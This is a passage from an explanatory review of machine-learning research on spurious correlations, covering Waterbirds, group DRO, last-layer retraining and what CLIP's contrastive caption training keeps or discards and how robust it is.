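Much of the research on spurious features uses the Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95 percent of the waterbirds are on an ocean or a lake and 95 percent of the landbirds are in a forest. Of the 4,795 training images, only 184 show a landbird on water and 56 a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the one of the four bird and background combinations where the model does worst.

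An ordinarily trained network scored 97.3 percent on average, with the groups weighted as in training, but only 60.0 percent on the worst group. It had classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It had apparently memorized some of these 56 using details that did not help it classify new images.

Hermann and colleagues tested their account on more natural images, using the same material. They kept the bird's predictivity at 99 percent and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background fell much faster than it would have for a statistically optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or removing the background's colour raised accuracy again.

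*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that the Waterbirds dataset labels three landbird species as waterbirds. Landbirds also outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, and *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* found that this majority acts as a second shortcut. A low score on waterbirds in a forest can therefore reflect mislabeling and class imbalance as well as reliance on the background.

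### How much a few counterexamples help

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, built versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 100, 95 or 50 percent of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4, 73.8 and 91.9 percent, respectively. They also trained networks on stacked images like Shah's, with a digit above a photograph, an item of clothing or a second digit. When the top digit always matched the label, the networks misclassified every image in at least one mismatched group. When it matched 99 or 95 percent of the time, they learned the lower half well.

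The last few percent matter so much because training pulls only weakly on a network that is already right almost every time. In standard training, each example pulls on the network's weights in proportion to the probability the network gives to the wrong label. Suppose a network has learned only the background, which matches the label in a share *p* of the pictures, and its confidence matches its accuracy. It gives the wrong label a probability of 1 − *p* on typical pictures and *p* on atypical ones. If the animal always matches the label, all of these pictures pull toward using the animal, with an average strength of 2*p*(1 − *p*). Half of this pull comes from the atypical pictures, however few they are. The strength is 0.5 before training, and after the network has learned the background it is 0.32 when *p* is 80 percent, 0.095 at 95 percent, 0.02 at 99 percent and zero at 100 percent.

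Hermann and colleagues mention related theoretical work by Pezeshki and colleagues, who call the effect gradient starvation. The calculation leaves out memorization, which gives a large network another way to reduce its error on atypical pictures.

| Experiment | Easy feature matches | Hard feature matches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked images (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 100% | 100% | 0% on the worst group |
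| Stacked images (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 99% or 95% | 100% | Hard feature learned well |
| Seven bands (Shah and colleagues) | 95% | 100% | Only the easy feature used |
| Strings of bits (Hermann and Lampinen) | 80% | 90% | Easy feature used more |

The bottom two rows show that counterexamples do not always suffice. In Shah's data, the simple feature was uninformative on a tenth of the examples but never strongly misleading, so those examples probably did less to correct the network. In Hermann and Lampinen's data, the hard feature was itself wrong one time in ten and the training set was very small. A developer therefore can't judge from a percentage alone whether a correlation is loose enough, because the difficulty gap between the features and the number of counterexamples also matter.

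Counterexamples also affect which features language models learn. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. When all the words of the second sentence occur in the first, the answer is usually "implies", and models learn this as a rule. MultiNLI, a large dataset for the task, contains only 727 pairs that break it. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) describes experiments in which pretrained language models learned from these rare pairs better than earlier models had. The advantage disappeared when the experimenters removed the pairs from the training data, while removing as many random examples did much less damage.

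### Learning a feature without using it

A network that classifies by the background may still have learned about the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues tested their Waterbirds networks on pictures of birds on plain grey backgrounds. One network scored 38.4 percent on its worst group in ordinary test pictures but 94 percent on the grey-background pictures, almost matching the 94.7 percent scored by a network trained on balanced data.

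The last layer of an image classifier computes a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspected that the features were adequate but the weights were wrong, so they replaced the last layer with a new one trained on a small set of images in which all four groups were equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 percent, while average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 percent. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which gender is a misleading cue for blond hair, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9 to 88.3 percent.

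These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have had useful features before they saw any Waterbirds images. But retraining the last layer also worked for the stacked-image networks, which started from random weights. Retraining recovered most of the accuracy for clothing and for the second digit, even when the top digit had always matched the label. For cars and trucks, it worked well only if the training data included some mismatches.

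Decoding can overstate what a network has learned, because some features can be decoded even from an untrained network. In one of Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, a linear classifier could identify which of 23 letters an untrained network had been given more than 60 percent of the time, against 4.3 percent by chance. Kirichenko and colleagues ran an additional baseline to check that training had contributed something. However, a new last layer can't always recover a feature the network doesn't use. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with strings of bits, the hard feature was reliably decodable only when the network was using it.

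Retraining the last layer was also much less effective against texture. On images whose shape and texture suggest different objects, a standard ImageNet network classified by shape 21.4 percent of the time. Training a new last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0 percent, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4 percent. In the 2025 work on hierarchical ambiguity sets, the accuracy of last-layer retraining on coloured digits dropped substantially when the make-up of a rare group changed between training and testing. Retraining on a balanced set corrects for the variation in that set, but 56 waterbirds on land can't represent every kind of variation.

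Where these results hold, they are encouraging for loosely supervised training, because a network can learn the features from plentiful loose data and a small, careful set can then be used to correct their weights. However, whoever builds the small set has to know which correlation to balance.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimizes the average error, so a network can have high error on a rare group without raising the average much. Sagawa and colleagues' method, group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), instead minimizes the error of the worst-performing group throughout training. It keeps a weight for each group, increases the weights of groups with high error, and updates the network mainly to reduce the error on those groups.

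Group DRO did not work reliably on its own. A large network can fit every training image, which leaves no training error to reduce in any group. To keep the network from memorizing the images, the method needed a strong penalty on large weights or an early end to training. With a strong penalty, group DRO reached 84.6 percent accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, while ordinary training with the same penalty fell to 21.3 percent because it fit the common groups at the expense of the rare one. Putting extra emphasis on small groups, whose test accuracy tends to fall furthest below their training accuracy, raised group DRO to 90.5 percent.

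On Waterbirds, giving rare groups a fixed, higher weight reached 88.0 percent, nearly as good as the 91.4 percent that group DRO reached after more extensive tuning. On MultiNLI, fixed weights reached 64.8 percent, slightly worse than ordinary training (66.4) and well below group DRO (77.7).

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, so someone must already suspect that the background matters and record it. The method can still help when the labels are somewhat inaccurate. In a test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was still 78.9 percent, compared with 86.7 percent with the correct groups and 37.8 percent with ordinary training. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a model can do worse on a group whose examples are more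 complex for it, even when the data is balanced and there is no obvious shortcut.

### Training classifiers to disagree

Group DRO can't help if every cow in the training set stands on grass, because there is no group of cows on sand to give weight to. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes a method for this case, DivDis, which needs a second, unlabeled set of pictures in which some cows stand on sand.

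The network has shared early layers and two or more output layers, called heads, which all learn to classify the labeled pictures correctly. On the unlabeled pictures, training pushes the heads' answers toward statistical independence, so that knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. One head can then learn to classify by animal and the other by background. Requiring opposite answers instead wouldn't ensure that the heads use different features, because one head could use the same feature as the other and reverse its output. A person then labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the more accurate head.

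On a version of Waterbirds with no counterexamples in the labeled data, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4 percent with two heads and 16 extra labels, while two networks trained separately and combined reached 34.8 percent. On the stacked digits and photographs, one extra label was enough to identify the better head. A person could also choose a head without new labels by looking at heatmaps that show which part of the image each head relies on.

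DivDis depends on having unlabeled pictures in which the correlation does not hold. If the cows in those pictures also stand only on grass, nothing in the training leads the heads to separate the animal from its background. The method can fail even with suitable pictures. On the original CelebA task, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0 percent, while a competing method, JTT, reached 81.1 percent when tuned using group labels.

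### Features that are needed but not sufficient

All these remedies are based on the assumption that the model would be better off without the spurious feature. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) argue in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that this is often false. If a review calls Spielberg's new film brilliant, replacing "Spielberg" with another name leaves the review positive. But if one sentence says that a difference grows and another says that it will not grow, removing "not" removes the contradiction. A model that always answers "contradiction" when "not" appears is relying on a spurious correlation, but a model that ignored the word could not do the task. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* gives a similar example from vision, where stripes help identify a zebra but also appear on pedestrian crossings.

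Joshi and colleagues express the difference with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. Both are low for Spielberg's name. "Not" has a high probability of necessity for contradiction and a low probability of sufficiency. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency, and concede that on a strict reading almost every word is spurious, because context can alter its effect. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) discusses a related disagreement about whether every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, or only those without a direct causal explanation.

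Irrelevant and necessary features respond differently to attempts to remove a model's reliance on them. Joshi and colleagues compared an irrelevant feature, a pair of exclamation marks added to some MultiNLI examples, with word overlap, which is often necessary. They balanced the training data so that neither feature predicted the label. A model trained on examples with exclamation marks then did about as well on examples without them. A model trained on pairs with high overlap still did worse on pairs with low overlap, because the amount of overlap affects which other features matter. Erasing information about overlap from the model's internal representation also reduced its accuracy, because this also removed information the model needed.

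Necessary features also make testing harder. To check whether a model relies on overlap alone, testers need pairs with high overlap and different answers, which means changing something else in the sentences. One such test, HANS, uses constructions that are rare in the training data. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", though the words overlap almost completely. On the HANS pairs where the first sentence does not imply the second, the language model RoBERTa-large was right 56.2 percent of the time, compared with 93.6 percent on similar high-overlap pairs from MultiNLI itself. The low score on HANS may therefore partly reflect unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on overlap.

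## What contrastive training on captions keeps and discards

A caption can name several things in a photograph, rather than the single thing named by a class label. CLIP, from Radford and colleagues, uses captions for contrastive learning, which pulls the representations of paired images and captions together and pushes those of unpaired ones apart. Earlier networks learned to predict the individual words in titles, descriptions and hashtags, but CLIP only has to match each picture in a group to its caption, so it mainly learns the details that help tell captions apart.

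### How CLIP's training works

CLIP has two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. According to *Fine-Grained Classification* (2025), CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

Each training step uses a batch of N pairs. The encoders process all the images and captions, and the program computes the cosine similarity between every image and every caption. This is 1 if two representations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The results fill a table with N rows and N columns, in which the N entries on the diagonal belong to real pairs and the other N² − N to wrong ones. Training then adjusts both encoders to reduce the loss

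L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ].

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and caption j, and both sums run from 1 to N. The temperature τ is a positive number that controls how much small differences in similarity count. The fraction in the first logarithm is the probability the model gives to the right caption for image i, among all captions in the batch. The fraction in the second is the probability it gives to the right image for caption i.

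Suppose a batch contains three photographs, and each caption names the animal and the place. Let the score s/τ be 3 for a matching animal plus 3 for a matching place.

| Photograph | "a cow in a field" | "a cow on a beach" | "a camel on a beach" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in a field | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Cow on a beach | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Camel on a beach | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The model gives the right caption a probability of 95 percent for the first and last photographs and 91 percent for the middle one, and the loss is 0.07. If the encoders represented only the animal, with a score of 6 for a match, both cow captions would score equally for either cow photograph, and the loss would be 0.46. Representing only the place would give the same loss, because the two beach pictures would be interchangeable. The loss is therefore lower when the encoders represent both the animal and the place.

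If the captions are shortened to "a cow", "a cow" and "a camel", the two cow captions have identical representations. No encoder can then match the two cow photographs to their own captions more than half of the time, and the loss cannot fall below 0.46. The loss would rise if the field made one cow photograph match "a cow" better than the other, so training pushes both photographs toward the same score for that caption, wherever the cows are standing.

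After training, CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with a written prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a cow", and choosing the class whose prompt is most similar.

### Attributes that captions omit or misstate

*On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a general theory of this effect of short captions. In its model, an image depends on a set of describable attributes, such as shape and colour, and on image-specific details, such as camera noise. A caption depends on some of those attributes and on text-specific details, such as tone. The attributes may be correlated in any way.

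Captions can differ from their images through selection bias, which leaves out certain attributes altogether, and perturbation bias, which sometimes replaces a mentioned attribute's value with a random one. In the paper's example, the captions always give the correct shape, never mention size and sometimes get the colour wrong, so a picture of a large black cat might have a caption about a red cat.

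The CLIP loss is hard to analyze directly, so Cai and colleagues study a simpler substitute:

E‖f(image) − g(caption)‖ − ½ [ H(f(image)) + H(g(caption)) ].

The encoders are f and g, and E‖…‖ is the average distance between the representations of a real pair. H is the entropy, which is highest when the representations are spread evenly over the available space. The first term pulls the two representations in each pair together, as the numerators of the CLIP loss do, and the second spreads representations out, roughly as the denominators do. Each representation contains as many numbers between 0 and 1 as there are attributes free of both biases.

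The lowest possible value of this objective is zero. To reach it, every image must have exactly the same representation as its caption, and the representations must fill the space evenly. Cai and colleagues prove that the representations then depend only on the attributes that captions neither omit nor perturb. The cat example shows why:

- **Size.** Large and small black cats can both come with the caption "a black cat". Each picture must have the same representation as its caption, so the large and small cats have the same representation too.
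- **Colour.** A picture of a black cat can come with "a black cat" or "a red cat". Both captions must have the picture's representation, so they must have the same one, and the colour makes no difference.
- **Shape.** The captions always get the shape right, so the encoders can agree on it. They can't give every shape the same representation, because that would leave most of the space empty.

The guarantee for shape is only local. Small changes in the retained attributes change the representation, but two very different combinations of them might still have the same representation. The revised version of the paper gives a counterexample to an earlier version's claim of full recovery of the retained attributes. In the counterexample, the encoders reach the minimum even though they map several combinations of two attributes to the same point.

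If captions never mention the background, the theory implies that a cow on a beach will have the same representation as a cow in a field. Leaving the background out of captions would then make the model more robust, which would support the optimistic expectation about loose supervision. Cai and colleagues suggest using this effect deliberately, by removing or randomizing caption words for attributes that are likely to change between training and use. They cite earlier work in which fine-tuning CLIP with randomly altered text made it more robust, even against adversarial attacks.

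The same mechanism discards details that a later task may need. A model trained on captions that never give an animal's size can't be relied on to tell a calf from a cow. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so more captions of the same kind wouldn't change the result. The problem is serious for spatial relations, which web captions rarely express. Cai and colleagues recommend more complete and consistent captions for models meant for many tasks.

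An attribute that the representation omits may still be predictable from the attributes it keeps. If the representation encodes a camel but not the background, someone can still guess that the background is sand. This doesn't hurt robustness, because the representation stays the same when the camel moves to grass. Omitting the object and keeping the background is more dangerous. Captions like "our trip to Devon" might teach a model to represent the countryside but not the cow. A classifier built on that representation could still predict "cow" from the countryside, but it would fail on a cow at the beach.

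### Experiments with controlled captions

Cai and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data with ten shared attributes. They trained encoders on pairs with different omissions and perturbations, then trained a small network to recover each attribute from the image representation. They measured recovery by R², the share of an attribute's variation that this network could predict.

| Captions | Attributes | R², correctly mentioned | R², omitted | R², perturbed |
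|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention 3 of 10 | Independent | 0.98–0.99 | 0.00–0.04 | – |
| Mention 3 of 10 | Correlated | 0.99–1.00 | 0.13–0.43 | – |
| Mention 8 of 10, perturb 2 of these | Independent | 0.96–0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Mention 8 of 10, perturb 2 of these | Correlated | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.57–0.68 |

When the attributes were independent, the omitted and perturbed ones disappeared almost completely from the representation, as the theory predicts. In the runs where captions mentioned three attributes, the representation could hold five numbers, so the encoders discarded the other attributes even though there was room for more. When the attributes were correlated, the discarded ones could still be partly predicted from the representation.

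In a further test, the researchers distorted two attributes that did not affect the correct answer. Classification on the distorted data improved when the training captions omitted or perturbed well-chosen attributes. On undistorted data, training on captions that mentioned more attributes generally gave better predictions.

The pattern also held for images. One dataset contains 460,800 real photographs of objects with seven independent factors, including colour, shape, size and camera height. When the captions mentioned only colour, colour was almost perfectly predictable from representations of two to four numbers, while the omitted factors were poorly predictable. A second dataset contains computer-generated scenes in which an object's colour depends partly on its position. Adding the horizontal position to these captions made colour partly predictable, although no caption mentioned colour.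 Some information about the sentence template also survived in the text representations, though according to the theorem it should disappear.

Evidence from web data is weaker. Cai and colleagues counted how often captions in LAION-400M, which has 400 million image-caption pairs, mentioned 146 concepts. On average, a colour appeared in 2.16 percent of captions, an object in 1.63 percent, and a term for photo editing effects in 0.0118 percent. Two models trained on this collection recognized animals and objects better than emotions or character traits. But recognizing that someone is "corrupt" is also much harder than recognizing a zebra, and the count doesn't show whether a concept is rarely mentioned because captions omit it or because it is rare in the pictures.

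### Captions that are usually right

According to the theorem, training discards an attribute completely if captions misstate it, however rarely. This seems to conflict with the finding that networks can learn from labels with many random errors. The apparent conflict comes from the theorem's use of a substitute for the real loss, which reaches its minimum only if every image matches its caption exactly. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute and the real loss need not have the same minima.

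Suppose each batch contains two cats, each equally likely to be black or red, and captions name the right colour 70 percent of the time. Encoders that ignore colour match captions to cats no better than chance, for a loss of 0.69. If encoders instead raise the score of an image-caption pair by 0.85 when the colours match, the average loss falls to 0.65. The real CLIP loss therefore rewards encoders for keeping an attribute that captions often misstate, though it gives that attribute less weight than a reliable one.

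The experiments provide little evidence about this case because their perturbations were so strong. In the simulations with independent attributes, the researchers altered each perturbed attribute 75 percent of the time, typically with noise about three times as large as the attribute's variation. In the captions for the real photographs, they replaced perturbed values with random ones 90 percent of the time. A caption then gave the right one of four shapes only 32.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance, so almost any method would have learned little about shape from these captions.

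Trained models are also far from the theorem's ideal minimum, where images and captions have identical representations. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Two Effects, One Trigger* that models of this kind place image and caption representations in separate regions, a separation called the modality gap. In the models they examined closely, two of the numbers in a representation were enough to tell every image from every caption.

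### When the background predicts the caption

With unlimited data and sufficiently flexible encoders, the CLIP loss is lowest when the score for an image and a caption equals, up to a constant,

log [ P(caption | image) / P(caption) ].

An image detail affects the score if it changes which captions are likely. The background does this when captions consistently name it, and Cai's theorem also implies that the representation will then include the background. This isn't necessarily harmful, because if the encoders represent animal and background separately, a prompt that mentions only a cow can still match a cow on a beach.

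The background can also matter when captions never name it. If a picture clearly shows a cow, the grass adds nothing to the probability of the caption "a cow". But if the animal is a distant brown shape, and 90 percent of cows and 10 percent of camels stand on grass, seeing grass multiplies the odds of "cow" over "camel" by nine. Cai's theorem rules this out by assuming that every image fully reveals its attributes and that the encoders are flexible enough to read them. Real pictures often don't fully reveal their attributes, and networks find some features much harder to extract than others. Captions that name Devon also reward encoders for recognizing pastures.

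A different simplification leads to a less optimistic result about omitted backgrounds. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, study linear encoders and a linear version of the contrastive loss. In their model, the score for an image and a caption is approximately a weighted sum of products of image features and caption features. Each weight is the covariance between the two features in the training data, which measures how strongly they vary together. For a prompt that names only the animal, the image features then have these weights:

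- animal: 1 + σ²
- background: 2p − 1

Here σ² is the variance of the animal's appearance within its class, and p is the share of training images in which the background matches the class. If σ² is 1 and the background nearly always matches, the weights are about 2 and 1. The background gets its weight from its correlation with the animal named in the captions, so the weight is the same even if the captions never mention the background. This contradicts what Cai's theorem predicts, because the linear loss rewards every correlation, while Cai's objective requires exact agreement.

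The contrastive model still does better in this setting than an ordinary supervised classifier trained on class labels. When the background is misleading, the contrastive model is right 69 percent of the time, while the classifier is right at most a third of the time. On data where the background is unrelated to the class, the contrastive model's overall accuracy is at least 81 percent, close to the maximum possible 85 percent.

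This advantage depends on captions that describe the animal in detail. If captions call it only "cow", without describing its appearance, the animal's weight falls to 1, and accuracy with a misleading background falls to about 50 percent, the same as guessing. Describing the cow helps because many pictures in a batch may show cows on grass, and details such as "brown calf" or "black bull" distinguish their captions when the grass doesn't. Detail about the background, such as the shade of the grass, makes almost no difference in this model.

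Captions for other classes can also help. If every picture labeled "tree" shows green leaves, a classifier trained on labels may treat green as part of what makes a tree. A contrastively trained model can learn that trees need not be green from a picture of a wolf whose caption also mentions a bare tree. Xue and colleagues find a sharp threshold for this effect. Suppose there are 10,000 classes, the misleading feature is ten times as strong as the true one, and features are a third as strong in pictures of other classes. The model is always right if captions mention each secondary feature more than about 36 percent of the time, and right at most half the time if they do so less often.

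Xue and colleagues tested how caption detail affects robustness, using images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and the background colour matched the group in 99.5 percent of training images. Contrastive training produced more robust models than supervised training only when the captions often specified the exact digit. Specifying the exact shade of the background had little effect.

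They also trained models on two collections of captioned photographs and tested them on six altered versions of ImageNet. Replacing the captions with class labels made the contrastive models less robust, as did removing comparisons between pictures of the same class. But the contrastive models were only about as accurate as the supervised ones on the altered images. They counted as more robust because they were less accurate on ordinary images, and so lost less accuracy on the altered ones. The networks were also small, and most were trained on top of existing encoders, so the experiments are limited evidence about why full-sized CLIP models have proved robust.

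### Details that captions mention only sometimes

Under Cai's selection bias, every caption in a dataset omits the same attributes, but web captions are less regular. One may mention that a cow is brown while another mentions only the cow. Schrodi and colleagues call the general problem information imbalance, meaning that an image contains far more information than its caption. The image encoder cannot predict which part the caption will mention, so it does best by giving most weight to what captions usually mention, which is typically the main object.

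One experiment used images of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, thickness, swelling and fractures. Every caption named the digit and between one and five of the other attributes. Models trained on more complete captions were less biased toward the digit and more accurate. When every caption mentioned a different attribute instead of the digit, the models became biased toward that attribute.

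This bias depends on how likely a caption is to mention something present in the image, rather than on how often the word appears in the whole dataset. In LAION-2B, a larger collection, attribute words are more common than object words. To separate the two explanations, Schrodi and colleagues made every digit word and attribute word equally common overall, while each caption still named its digit. They measured how much more similar two image representations were when the images shared a digit than when they shared an attribute. The difference was between 0.34 and 0.41, depending on the size of the representation. When captions mentioned every attribute, it fell to between 0.14 and 0.22, still favoring digits even though attribute words were then more common than digit words.

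A model that is biased toward objects can still recognize attributes well. Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 existing models and found no clear relation between the size of the bias and accuracy at recognizing attributes. Models that were better at recognizing objects were usually better at recognizing attributes too.

To test real captions, they trained CLIP models on about 9 million web images with full, half or quarter captions. The full-caption and half-caption models reached nearly the same loss on held-out data, but the full-caption model was clearly better at matching images to texts. They suggest that the half-caption model kept its loss low by becoming less confident, rather than by aligning images and texts equally well. A developer who looked only at the loss would have missed the difference, as can happen with held-out accuracy in classification.

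Contrastive training favours what images and captions have in common, so its value depends on how much of the information needed for a task appears in both. Fang, Zhang and Chan (2025), in *To Align or Not to Align*, tested this by training separate encoders for two kinds of input on a prediction task and adding a contrastive loss with an adjustable weight λ. At λ = 0, the encoders learn independently, and a larger λ pushes their representations closer together. On synthetic data where most of the useful information was in both inputs, accuracy rose with λ and then levelled off. When each input also had useful information of its own, balancing the two losses gave the best results.

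The researchers also estimated the shared information in real datasets. In one that pairs images of digits with audio, the two had 0.17 units of useful information in common. The images had another 0.97 units of their own, and the audio had only 0.03. Stronger alignment slightly improved the audio encoder up to a point, which makes sense because it had little unique information to lose. An image encoder that kept only what the audio shared would lose most of the information that identifies the digit.

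## What tests of image-text models show

OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that CLIP only matched the standard image network ResNet-50 in general performance but outperformed existing systems on sketches, cartoons, statues, and objects photographed from odd angles against random backgrounds. A sketch of a cow keeps the animal's outline but loses its colour, its hide and usually the field behind it, so a model that recognizes cows in both sketches and photographs is unlikely to depend on any one of the missing cues.

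*Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) reports results on 100 of ImageNet's categories. A CLIP model trained on 400 million captioned images correctly classified 90.0 percent of ordinary test photographs and averaged 70.7 percent across four altered test sets, two of which contain sketches and other renditions. A network trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million labeled photographs scored 73.6 percent on the ordinary photographs and averaged 23.8 percent on the altered sets.

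In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) looked for signs of such concepts inside CLIP. They examined single neurons, the units that make up a network, by finding or generating the images that most activate each one. One neuron responds to a photograph of a spider, to the written word "spider" and to the comic character Spider-Man. Neuroscientists had already found a similar neuron in the human brain that responds to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

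These neurons are evidence of broad association, which is only part of having a concept. A neuron that responds to both spiders and Spider-Man does not distinguish the animal from the superhero. Some associations are also harmful, such as the link between a "Middle East" neuron and terrorism. Some knowledge has no neuron of its own. For example, OpenAI found that CLIP can often recognize a photograph taken in San Francisco, but the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron.

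The same breadth allows a written word to override the object in a picture. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* shows a photograph of a meerkat with the word "iPod" written over it eight times. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5 percent and "meerkat" 0.2 percent. A handwritten note is enough for this kind of attack, and The Decoder shows an apple that CLIP classified as an iPod because of one. Dollar signs had a similar effect. They activated a neuron for finance, and CLIP classified a dog as a piggy bank.

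The training signal probably rewards this behaviour. A photograph of a shop sign often has a caption that repeats the words on the sign, so reading them helps the model match the picture to its caption. Written words are a very good proxy for what a picture shows, but the proxy fails when the words are false, as when an apple has the wrong label on it.

### Where the robustness comes from

Models that do better on ordinary photographs usually do better on altered ones too, so a fair comparison has to allow for ordinary accuracy. The standard measure, effective robustness, is

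ρ = A₂ − β(A₁),

where A₁ is a model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and A₂ its accuracy on an altered set. The function β gives the altered-set accuracy that is typical of ImageNet-trained models with the same A₁. On ImageNetV2, a repeat of the original test set with newly collected photographs, most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points and CLIP loses about 6. If both started at 75 percent, CLIP's effective robustness would be 6 points.

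Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness advantage: the size of the training set, the kinds of images in it, the captions, the prompts and the contrastive loss. Earlier work had ruled out size, because training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness the same.

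To isolate the effect of the captions, the researchers needed photographs that had both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet came from the photo site Flickr, so they traced the images back and recovered the photographers' titles, descriptions and tags. Their dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images, and the text for 94 percent of them contains the name of the right class.

A CLIP model trained on these captions, a looser signal than class labels, classified 31.5 percent of ImageNet's test images correctly, while an ordinary classifier trained on the labels of the same photographs reached 48.7 percent. When the researchers plotted accuracy on altered images against ordinary accuracy, both models fell on roughly the same line, so the captions had added no effective robustness to distribution shift. Replacing each caption with a template such as "a photo of a payphone" raised CLIP's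 accuracy to 50.5 percent. Starting from the text encoder of OpenAI's own CLIP also improved accuracy, but neither change improved effective robustness.

Changing the training images did affect robustness. Fang and colleagues used YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP training produces effective robustness. They first trained a network on the images alone with SimCLR, a contrastive method that pairs two modified copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7 percent on ordinary images and an average of 18.8 percent on altered ones, close to the 37.9 and 19.9 percent of a CLIP model trained on all the captions. Neither prompts nor the contrastive loss explained the gain, since over a hundred variations in prompting produced no real improvement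 and contrastive methods trained on ImageNet's images had little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues conclude that variety in the training images explains almost all of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers train on varied images without paying anyone to label them. This partly supports the optimistic expectation about loose supervision, since a loose signal gives access to data in which accidental correlations are weaker, but it does not show that looseness itself filters those correlations out.

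One weakness of the experiment is that the caption-trained model was wrong on more than two thirds of ordinary images. Feuer and colleagues warn that trends among inaccurate models may not hold for accurate ones. They ran a similar comparison with ordinary classifiers, using class names that a program found in the captions as labels. On two large web collections, including LAION, these classifiers were sometimes more robust than CLIP models trained on the same data, but on YFCC they were always less robust. The training method therefore also affects robustness, but which method is better depends on the data.

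Feuer and colleagues then assembled 100-class datasets on which both methods could reach higher accuracy. The best mixture had 713,000 images, about a third with careful labels and the rest with labels taken from captions. A classifier trained on it scored 83.3 percent on ordinary images and 54.6 percent on altered ones, while a CLIP model trained on the same images with captions scored 53.0 and 29.6 percent. CLIP training needed 13.7 million LAION images to reach 52.3 percent on the altered images. But with caption-derived labels alone, the classifier learned nothing, while CLIP models reached about 40 percent on ordinary images. The classifier's advantage therefore depended on having some carefully labeled images.

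The same work gives a realistic example of label errors that do unequal damage. A program matching captions to class names labeled 89 percent of its images correctly, and a large CLIP model labeled 90 percent correctly. With equal numbers of images, classifiers trained on the program's labels were right 71.4 percent of the time and those trained on CLIP's labels 77.8 percent, compared with 80.1 percent for careful labels. Since the two sources had nearly the same error rate, the kind of error must account for most of the difference.

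Santurkar and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, tested whether captions are better than no text at all. As Feuer and colleagues summarize the result, CLIP-style training beat image-only SimCLR at learning features for new tasks when the dataset was large enough and the captions were descriptive and consistent. This is compatible with Fang's finding. A network can learn more from images with good captions than from images alone, even if the captions don't make it more robust than labels for the same images would.

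Descriptive captions may also help with rare classes. Web collections contain thousands of times more pictures of some things than of others, and a classifier trained on them tends to do poorly on the rare ones. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that CLIP's accuracy on a class depends less on how common the class is than an ordinary classifier's does. Part of the reason is that an ordinary classifier compares every picture with all 1,000 classes, while a batch of 1,024 pairs from ImageNet-Captions contains only about 600, so a rare class competes with fewer common ones at each step. When the researchers trained an ordinary classifier to choose from a random subset of classes at each step, it became about as resistant to imbalance as CLIP trained on template captions. More descriptive captions made CLIP more accurate and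 even less affected by class frequency. However, a model could recognize rare animals as readily as common ones and still rely on their backgrounds.

### Polar bears on grass

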